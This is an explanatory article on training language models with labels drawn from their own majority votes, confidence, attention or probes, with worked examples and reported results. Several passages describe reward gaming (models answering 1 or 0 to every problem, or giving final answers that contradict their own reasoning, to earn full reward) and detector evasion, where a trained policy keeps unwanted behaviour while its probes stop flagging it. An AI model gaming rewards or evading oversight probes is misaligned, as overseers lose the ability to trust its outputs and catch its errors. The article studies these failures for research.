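# Training AI models on labels from their own attention, confidence or probes: self-confirming errors and loss of oversight

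## How a model's internal signals become training labels

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text. In most cases, they then train it again on judgements of its own responses, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two replies is less rude. These judgements usually come from people, answer keys or automatic tests, but a newer family of methods, called *self-labelling*, takes them from the model itself. These methods compute an *internal signal*, such as how often the model's answers agree with one another or what pattern of activity a response produces inside the network, and use it to decide which responses training will reward, prefer or keep.

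One reason to train on a model's internal signals is that expert labels are expensive, and reliable ones become hard to get once models match the experts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give another reason, which is that a network's internals may contain information that its text does not, such as whether an answer is honest.

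Training on a model's own predictions is older than language models. In 2004, *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, by Grandvalet and Bengio, studied classifiers trained on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It added a term to the training objective that favours low entropy on the unlabelled examples, meaning predictions that put nearly all their probability on one class. The term, whose weight is λ, helps only if the classes form separate clusters. In simulations it lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. When the classes cut across the clusters, cross-validation pushed λ close to zero and the method did no damage. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) reached an equivalent objective more simply, by training on the class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability as if it were the true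 label. This substitute label is called a *pseudo-label*. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, adding pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones cut the error from 21.9% to 16.2%. The standard warning about these methods comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is now usually shortened to say that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

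### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training. A *reward* is a number assigned to a rollout. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make rollouts with high rewards more likely.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparison. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an advantage for each:

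advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage depends only on how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group, so if every rollout earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Most such training also includes a *KL penalty* of strength β, which penalises the policy for moving its output distribution away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward is accurate and preserves some variety in what it writes. The best policy under reward plus penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β)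 and rescales. If two responses start out equally likely and receive rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy favours the rewarded one by about 73% to 27% at β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but doesn't affect whether it moves towards the truth.

A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on a fixed set of such pairs and samples no new responses along the way. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard model of preference, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then turn the formula for the best policy around, so that a response's reward becomes β times the log of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference does, plus a term that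 depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference and the pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy's probability for a response, π_ref is the reference model's, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the policy still ranks against the label. The formula doesn't depend on who or what labelled the pair, although Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind. A wrong label therefore affects training as strongly as a right one, and more strongly if the policy had ranked the pair correctly.

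### Four signals and one prompt

Take this prompt: "A shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The answer is 50. A common slip is to add 20% to 40 and get 48. Suppose that the policy produces eight rollouts, of which five end in 48 and three in 50, and that a method has to choose between one response of each kind. With invented but plausible numbers, the four signals might come out like this:

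| Signal | Response ending in 48 | Response ending in 50 | Marked as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: share of the eight rollouts | 0.63 | 0.38 | 48 |
| Confidence: average token probability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 48 |
| Attention: share on "after a 20% discount" | 0.18 | 0.30 | 50 |
| Probe: estimated chance of being correct | 0.35 | 0.70 | 50 |

The agreement method uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that matches it. In this example, five rollouts share the same wrong answer and three are right, so the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. GRPO therefore gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. With an answer key, the right rollouts would have received +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. The method also needs answers that a program can extract and compare, which, as He and colleagues note,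 suits mathematics but excludes many other tasks.

Confidence comes from the probabilities that the policy gave to the tokens as it wrote them. Several methods turn these into one number. They fail in different ways under training, but all measure how probable a response is under the policy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns against reading any of these numbers as the probability that the response is correct unless the number has been calibrated separately.

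A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, the network takes in information from the tokens before it in proportions called *attention weights*, which add up to one. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Anyone who labels by attention must therefore choose which heads to read and what pattern to prefer. The rule in the table favours the response that attends more to the words about the discount. It picks the right answer there, but a response can attend closely to the right words and still get the arithmetic wrong.

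A *probe* is a small classifier, fitted on examples whose labels are already known, that detects a concept from the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as they process text. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, respond to toxic comments. They averaged the activations at each layer over the response and took toxicity labels from a separate classifier that read only the text. They fitted each probe by logistic regression on 500 such examples and kept the layer where the probes worked best. A correctness probe for the shirt problem would need responses to other problems with verified answers.

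Any of these signals can label a preference pair, serve as a reward, or act as a *filter* that keeps some training examples and drops the rest. If a filter keeps a prompt only when at least three quarters of the rollouts agree, it drops the shirt problem, where five out of eight agree, and the policy learns nothing from it. If agreement is the reward instead, those five votes push the policy towards 48. A filter also treats all the examples it keeps equally, whereas a reward keeps scoring new rollouts, so the policy can keep gaining by finding responses that score higher. Filters can still let errors through. A 60% threshold would put 48 into the training data as the correct answer.

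### Measuring a detector

To tell whether a signal survives training, we first need to measure how well it works. One measure is the *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"), which for a lie detector is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. For example, if a detector gives four lies scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four honest statements scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

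The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that the detector catches at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four lies, or 75%, and wrongly flags one honest statement. At 0.75, it catches half of the lies and flags no honest statements.

If every score were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.81 because the order of the scores would not change, but the detector would catch nothing at the old threshold of 0.5. Overseers could reset the threshold if they had fresh labels, but without them the model would appear never to lie.

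After training, researchers can compute an AUC for three probes: the one that supplied the labels, a *held-out probe* used only as a check and not in training, and a new probe fitted to the trained model. If the held-out probe still works, that is evidence that the policy has not merely learned to evade one detector. If the old probes fail but the new one works, the network still contains the information but represents it differently, and researchers need new labelled examples to find it again.

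### Two separate risks

A *self-confirming error* is a mistake that the signal labels as correct, so that training makes the mistake more likely and the next label more confident. In the shirt problem, five votes for 48 become six, then eight. Researchers saw this in image classifiers before they saw it in language models. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that fit their own wrong predictions and are then hard to correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels gave an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident, cut that to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, blending alone gave an error rate of 32.1%, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of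 truly labelled images for every batch.

He and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether or not it was right. This helps when the preferred answer is correct, because the model then gives it more reliably. The case for self-labelling therefore depends largely on how often the model's initial preference is correct.

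The other risk is to oversight, because a signal may stop tracking what it used to measure. In the worst case, called *evasion*, the policy keeps the unwanted behaviour but no longer triggers the detector used in training. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the one called extremal fits probes best. Optimization carries a system outside the range in which the measure and the goal went together, so a probe fitted to the original model's activations is not guaranteed to work on those of a heavily trained one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it sets the goal back. They prove that the form that applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

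Self-confirming errors and loss of oversight can each occur without the other. For example, majority voting might teach the policy to answer 48 every time, while a correctness probe that was not used in training still gives that answer a low score, so overseers can detect the error. Wehner and Fritz measured the reverse case in a comparison that used the text classifier instead of a probe to label the preference pairs. Because the labels came from outside the policy, its mistakes could not confirm themselves, and toxic responses fell from 23% to 11%. Yet the AUC of toxicity probes fitted before training dropped to 0.87, and probes fitted afterwards reached only 0.77. The experiment used a single random seed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that ordinary training can make a detector less accurate even without optimizing against it.

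Self-confirming errors and loss of oversight also occur together. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for three kinds of confidence in turn and found almost no correlation between the reward and accuracy during training. One of the three rewards raised the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Without an answer key, someone watching the reward could not have told that accuracy was falling.

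### Three questions to ask of any method

A *live labeller* computes its signal from the current policy, so its labels change during training. Lee's pseudo-labels were live because the network recomputed them at every weight update. A *frozen labeller* uses a fixed earlier copy of the model. Wehner and Fritz used one to build their DPO pairs. They sampled five responses per prompt from the untrained model, scored them once with the probe, and marked the least toxic as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. A frozen labeller cannot become more confident in its mistakes, but the mistakes it has already made stay in the data. Yang and colleagues add that fixed data may poorly cover what the policy writes later. A probe with fixed weights is still a live labeller if it reads the current policy's activations, because those change with every update.

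An *outside anchor* is information from beyond the model, such as verified answers or another grader's labels, that ties a signal to the truth. Majority votes and raw confidence have no outside anchor, but a probe gets one from the labels it is fitted to, along with any errors in them. An anchor is stronger if it stays in place during training than if it is used only beforehand. Lee trained on true labels alongside the pseudo-labels throughout. Grandvalet and Bengio could reduce λ, the weight on their extra term, to zero only because they had labelled examples to test whether the term was helping.

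Training can use a signal as a score or differentiate through it. A score ranks finished responses, and the optimizer receives only that ranking. Differentiating through a probe makes its output part of the loss and backpropagates from that output into the network's activations. The optimizer then receives the direction in which to change each activation the probe reads to lower the probe's output, whether or not the model's behaviour also changes.

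## Majority votes over the model's own answers

When most of a language model's attempts at a maths problem end in the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than when the attempts scatter. Developers already used this to improve the answers of finished models, by sampling many responses and keeping the most common answer. In 2025, two groups started using the most common answer as a training signal at about the same time. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) called their version Self-Rewarded Training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called theirs test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*, because it trains on the test questions without the correct answers.

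### How Self-Rewarded Training works

Each training step starts with 16 maths problems. The policy generates 32 responses to each, and the majority vote sets the rewards as in the shirt problem, with 1 for a response that matches the most common answer and 0 for any other. The optimizer makes one update, and the next step uses new problems and votes from the updated policy, so the labeller is live. Voting adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning needs the 32 responses anyway.

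The optimizer is RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same problem from each response's reward. If 20 of the 32 responses agree, each of those 20 has an advantage of +0.39 and each of the other 12 has an advantage of −0.65.

Shafayat and colleagues expect the method to help as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single response. Before training, this was true on three of their test sets.

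### A rise, then a fall

In their main experiments, Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. They trained it separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions; 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection; and 919 from the 1983 to 2023 AIME, an American invitational exam. They tested each model on three sets it had not trained on: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, an easier competition. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with an answer key.

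Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy at its peak, whichever problem set it trained on. On MATH and AIME problems, its best accuracy matched that of training with the answer key, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, its accuracy at first rose as fast as the answer-key run's, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that the answer-key run eventually reached. It then fell while the answer-key run kept improving. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had seen every DAPO problem once.

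As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original model's.

Zuo and colleagues reported an even larger early gain. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. After 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Results varied with the subject and the model. The same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct's fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

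The figures compare single responses, and a majority vote by the untrained model would also have beaten its single responses, so part of such a gain was available without any training. Shafayat and colleagues more strictly compared majority votes before and after training on the test questions, and found a noticeable but fairly small improvement. Still, early in training, majority votes do seem to work about as well as answer keys. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 67.8% on 500 MATH problems after training on majority votes, 67.4% after GRPO with an answer key, and 63.6% untrained.

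### What one update does

He and colleagues worked out how this reward changes the policy's answers to a single problem. They start from the formula for the best policy under reward plus KL penalty. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the formula's multiplier is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If p is the majority answer's share of the probability before the update, its share afterwards is

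p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Put differently, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

Take a problem on which the policy gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, with the remaining 25% scattered over other wrong answers. At β = 1 the multiplier is 2.72, and three full updates go like this:

| Updates | Wrong answer with most votes | Right answer | All other answers |
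|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so the right answer's share shrinks in the same proportion as the shares of the scattered wrong ones. If the right answer had started with 40%, it would have grown to 93% instead, so a lead of five percentage points in the untrained model decides the outcome.

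The table assumes that each round's KL penalty pulls the policy towards where it was at the start of that round. If the penalty instead always pulls towards the model from before the first round, as it usually does, the best policy at β = 1 gives the wrong answer a probability of 64%, and further rounds don't raise it. In practice this makes little difference, because developers use far weaker penalties. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the best policy put almost all its probability on the majority answer, and He and colleagues' default runs had no KL penalty. Real training goes more slowly because the optimizer takes only a small step towards the best policy after each vote.

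### Does the majority share have to reach 100%?

He and colleagues state a theorem about this update. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer to the problem never changes and that its share rises at every step. They conclude that the share converges to 1 geometrically, with the gap between the share and 1 multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step.

Those assumptions don't guarantee that conclusion. For example, a share could rise from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5% and 48.75%, with each rise half as large as the last, and never pass 50%.

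The proof in the appendix replaces the second assumption with a stronger one, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the full-step share. Write ε for the combined share of all the other answers and α for e^(1/β). An update that covers exactly the fraction η then gives

ε′ = ε · [1 − η(α − 1)(1 − ε) / (α − (α − 1)ε)]

The bracket is always below 1, so ε falls. The proof in the appendix that ε falls to zero uses 1 − η(α − 1)/α as an upper bound on the bracket. But this is the smallest value the bracket can take for a given η, so the inequality is reversed. The conclusion still holds with a small repair to the proof. Because ε always falls, the bracket evaluated at the minimum η never exceeds its value at the first step, which is below 1. Therefore ε falls to zero at least geometrically.

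The rate of e^(−1/β) is correct only for full steps, and only near the end. In the worked example, the other answers' share shrinks by a factor of 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, and this factor approaches 0.37.

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, so convergence does happen under these conditions. But their ordinary runs use only eight responses, and a vote that small often fails to pick the policy's most likely answer. In the worked example, the right answer would get more votes than the leading wrong one in about 36% of eight-response votes, and still in about a third of 32-response votes. When two answers are nearly tied, either can pull ahead in the first few steps, so the theorem fits best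 where one answer starts with a clear lead.

### Locked-in errors and the same answer to everything

The theorem, applied to one problem at a time, can't explain a fall in accuracy towards zero. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 problems right on an average single attempt, and its majority answer is right on 60. If training makes the model always give its initial majority answer to each problem, it ends up with 60 right. It also gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 40, and these are self-confirming errors. The model is still more accurate than before, and this sharpening towards the majority answer probably accounts for much of the early rise.

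The initial majority-vote accuracy isn't a strict ceiling either. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems and found that the accuracy of its majority answers rose along with that of its single responses, so the trained model passed the untrained model's majority vote. They attribute this to the labels, which are regenerated during training and improve as the model does. This requires training on some problems to change the vote on others, an effect that a theorem about a single problem doesn't cover.

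A wrong label can also do less damage than it seems to. Suppose that two of eight responses give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The repeated wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label, but the other five wrong answers still get a reward of 0, as they would with an answer key, so five of the eight rewards are correct. The update still makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely, along with the other five.

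Sharpening can make it harder for overseers to spot wrong answers, even when it raises accuracy. Before this training, strong agreement among the model's answers to a problem suggested that the answer was right. Once the model answers each problem the same way every time, agreement is 100% on all of them. If 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, agreement then separates the two groups no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). Overseers who kept a copy of the untrained model could still measure its agreement on new problems.

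The collapse on DAPO was different. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs after 1,200 steps and found that it answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by random words. One full response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Before training, the model had worked through the same problem, about perfect squares below 2023, in an orderly way.

This happens because the reward compares responses only with other responses to the same problem. A policy that answers 1 to every problem earns the maximum reward. A policy that gives each problem its own consistent answer earns the same reward, but it has to learn thousands of separate answers, and on hard problems its answers vary. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on such problems, becoming consistent is easier for the model than learning to solve them. They argue on theoretical grounds that the objective permits giving every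 problem the same answer, so longer training should be expected to produce that policy.

For nearly every problem, a switch to 1 also changes the majority answer, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. Locked-in errors and the uniform answer therefore need separate explanations, although He and colleagues tend to describe the whole decline as sharpening gone wrong. Their own results suggest that sharpening is only part of the cause. They trained seven models on majority votes under deliberately aggressive settings, and in every model *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match what an answer key would have given, fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Sharpening alone would have left reward accuracy at about the share of problems whose first majority answer was right. To fall below 1%, a model's majority answer has to be wrong on almost every problem, including those where it was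 right at first.

He and colleagues propose using the timing of this drop to predict how much a base model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key, since models that collapsed later also gained more from that training. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. It does require an answer key, although they describe it as needing no labels, because reward accuracy as they define it compares each reward with the true answer.

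In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority votes as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a mechanics problem, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every other response to the same problem also ended in 0. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem.

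In these two responses, the model could still do the science, but training had made it submit answers that didn't follow from its reasoning. A reader of the full text would have spotted the problem at once, while a program that counted final answers would have recorded perfect agreement. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B outputs contained no such reasoning. In both cases, an overseer could have caught the collapse without an answer key by checking how often the same final answer appeared across unrelated problems.

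### Why thirty problems did not collapse

Shafayat and colleagues also ran their method on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy rose and then held steady. The responses became uniform within each problem, and by the end nearly every problem had its own answer that the model always gave.

They conjecture an explanation based on the advantages. With so few problems, the model soon settles on a majority answer for each one by reinforcing whatever reasoning led to it. Once all 32 responses to a problem agree, every advantage is zero. When this is true of all 30 problems, training effectively stops, before the model has been pushed toward giving the same answer to every problem. With a large dataset, training doesn't stop in this way, because each step brings new problems on which the responses still disagree, and each disagreement pushes the model to become more consistent in general.

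He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same results at 32 and 512 problems. After training on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half that with 512. He and colleagues interpret this as local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to particular problems and its general behaviour changes little.

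He and colleagues then built the small set from 32 problems on which more than 40% of the untrained model's responses agreed on a wrong answer, so that nearly every label would be wrong from the start. After 100 steps none of the labels was right, but the model still hadn't collapsed, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Correct labels can hardly have caused that improvement. They cite earlier work that traces early gains in this kind of training to the model learning the expected answer format, and wrong labels could teach that just as well. Any early gain in this section may therefore be partly due to something other than better mathematics.

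The number of problems can't be the only factor, and their difficulty seems to matter at least as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for ten passes on 919 older AIME problems, well above the 512 at which He and colleagues saw collapse, without losing accuracy. That was only about 570 steps, though, so the run may have ended too early to show a decline. On the 12,000 easier problems in MATH, accuracy held steady for two passes, or about 1,500 steps, before it fell.

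### What brings the collapse forward

In He and colleagues' runs on the full DAPO set, training collapsed sooner when the majority vote was taken over more responses. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, and He and colleagues think this also speeds up convergence on that answer. The model collapsed even sooner, within 20 steps, when the optimizer made many small updates from one batch of responses, so that the rewards came from an outdated policy.

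A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the model's collapse by about 40 steps but made training less steady. When He and colleagues combined all the settings that had helped, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Larger models did not take longer to fail. Qwen3-4B-Base failed well before the 1.7B version, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics failed about 40 steps before the three-billion-parameter version. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from majority votes because their votes are more accurate. These findings are compatible because Zuo and colleagues trained on small test sets, where collapse is rare.

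A model's prior training seems to matter more than its size. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems, with 16 responses per vote, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. They then trained the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After that, training on majority votes produced clear gains, but it did not when the fine-tuning data contained only final solutions. The written-out reasoning ended in verified answers, so the model had already learned from answers checked by an outside source before the voting began.

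### Three remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to keep the early gain on DAPO and avoid the fall.

*Early stopping* uses a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to end training. In this case, 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was held out, and training stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so it was also close to its best. A few labels are therefore enough to show that the reward has stopped tracking correctness. However, training ends at a point where the run trained with the answer key keeps improving, and stopping does not correct errors the model has already learned.

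*Fixed labels* come from the model before training. Shafayat and colleagues had it vote once on every problem, stored the results, and rewarded the policy for matching them. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with the live vote. A policy that answers 1 to everything now earns a reward only on problems whose stored label happens to be 1, so repeating one answer is no longer an easy way to earn reward. The result also suggests that having labels improve along with the model, the main theoretical advantage of the live vote, added little here.

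Many of the stored labels are wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing a share of the correct answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the kind of error a stored vote contains. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models began to do worse at 50%, and on mathematics they fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones.

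Fixed labels don't prevent collapse if the responses are fixed too. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems once, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. Shafayat and colleagues stored only the labels and kept sampling new responses from the current policy. Co-rewarding is meant as a compromise between fixed labels and labels from the current model. It takes labels from answers to rephrased questions or from a slowly updated copy of the model.

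*Training on easy problems* keeps the live vote but limits which problems the model votes on. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They ranked difficulty either by how often the untrained model got a problem right, which requires an answer key, or by the size of the majority, which doesn't. On either subset, the model trained for three passes, or nearly 1,100 steps, without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with an answer key on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base, which also collapsed on the full set, stayed stable on the same subsets.

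On the easy problems, the reward quickly rose close to 1 and settled at about 0.9, so a high reward is not a warning sign in itself. On the full set, the warning was a sudden jump in both reward and KL divergence, and KL divergence stayed much lower on the easy problems. Shafayat and colleagues think the high reward may even protect the model, because when responses already agree, the model has little to learn from them and little pressure to find a shortcut. If so, easy problems may only delay collapse, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training could still end in it. Choosing problems by the size of the majority also keeps any problem on which the untrained model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because it ranks as easy.

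## Confidence and entropy as the reward

Unlike a majority vote, confidence is available for any text, because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. In 2025, several groups trained models to become more confident and reported gains in mathematics close to those from training with an answer key.

### Three measures of confidence

At each position in a response, the policy gives a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. *Entropy* measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

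entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A token-entropy reward is minus the entropy, averaged over the positions in the response.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty* instead. Self-certainty is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the policy's distribution, again averaged over positions. With |V| tokens in the vocabulary, its value at one position is

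self-certainty = −(1/|V|) Σ log( |V| · p(v) )

*Sequence probability*, a simpler measure, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated. A variant averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Papers in this field confusingly call this variant trajectory-level entropy.

Suppose that the policy is about to write its final answer to the shirt problem, and that its vocabulary contains only 50, 48, 32 and 60. With natural logarithms, the measures come out like this:

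| State of the policy | Probabilities of 50, 48, 32, 60 | Self-certainty | Entropy | Probability if it writes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Leaning towards 50 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Nearly sure of 50 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Torn between 50 and 48 | 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

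Entropy ranks the nearly sure policy as the most confident, but self-certainty ranks the torn one higher. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on how little probability the policy gives to the unlikely ones. Neither measure depends on which token is correct, so both would stay the same if 50 and 48 swapped probabilities.

Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with the model's self-certainty. Majority-vote training stops once all the responses agree, but training on confidence can continue because the scores almost never tie, and GRPO scales even tiny differences between them into full-sized advantages.

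A confidence reward also grows as the policy changes, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty. Suppose one 200-token response is twice as likely as another under the original model, the reward is the average log-probability per token, and β = 0.005. The best policy then weights each response by its original probability times its current probability. The ratio of the two responses' probabilities is 4 to 1 after one full update, 8 to 1 after two and 16 to 1 after three, even though the penalty still pulls towards the original model. If the reward stayed fixed, the ratio would stop at 4 to 1.

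### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, base models not yet trained to follow instructions, on 7,500 MATH problems. Each update used 128 problems with seven responses each. With Intuitor, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. GRPO with an answer key reached 63.6% and 82.6%. The training data included no programming, but Intuitor raised the model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with the answer key lowered it to 8.5%.

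The 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after training without a single correct answer. At first the model mostly produced repetitive text, and Zhao and colleagues report that it learned to write coherent reasoning. This training is very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so it must already have had most of that ability.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RENT, a method that rewards a model for low token entropy. The researchers used it to train six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. The researchers also trained the models with a reward for correct formatting alone, to check whether they had only learned to present their answers properly, for example in a box. RENT beat the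 formatting reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test.

However, for every test except GSM8K, the models were trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT raised five of the six models by at most 1.1 points, and the formatting reward beat it on three of the six. Four of the models had limited room to improve because they already scored above 85%, but the evidence that the gains carry over to new questions is still much weaker.

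### After the first 20 updates

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, used almost the same set-up as Intuitor and measured accuracy every 20 updates. With self-certainty as the reward, the scores (in percent) were:

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
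| 20 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 75.6 | 59.1 | 80.2 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 70.1 | 53.4 | 75.0 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 74.5 |

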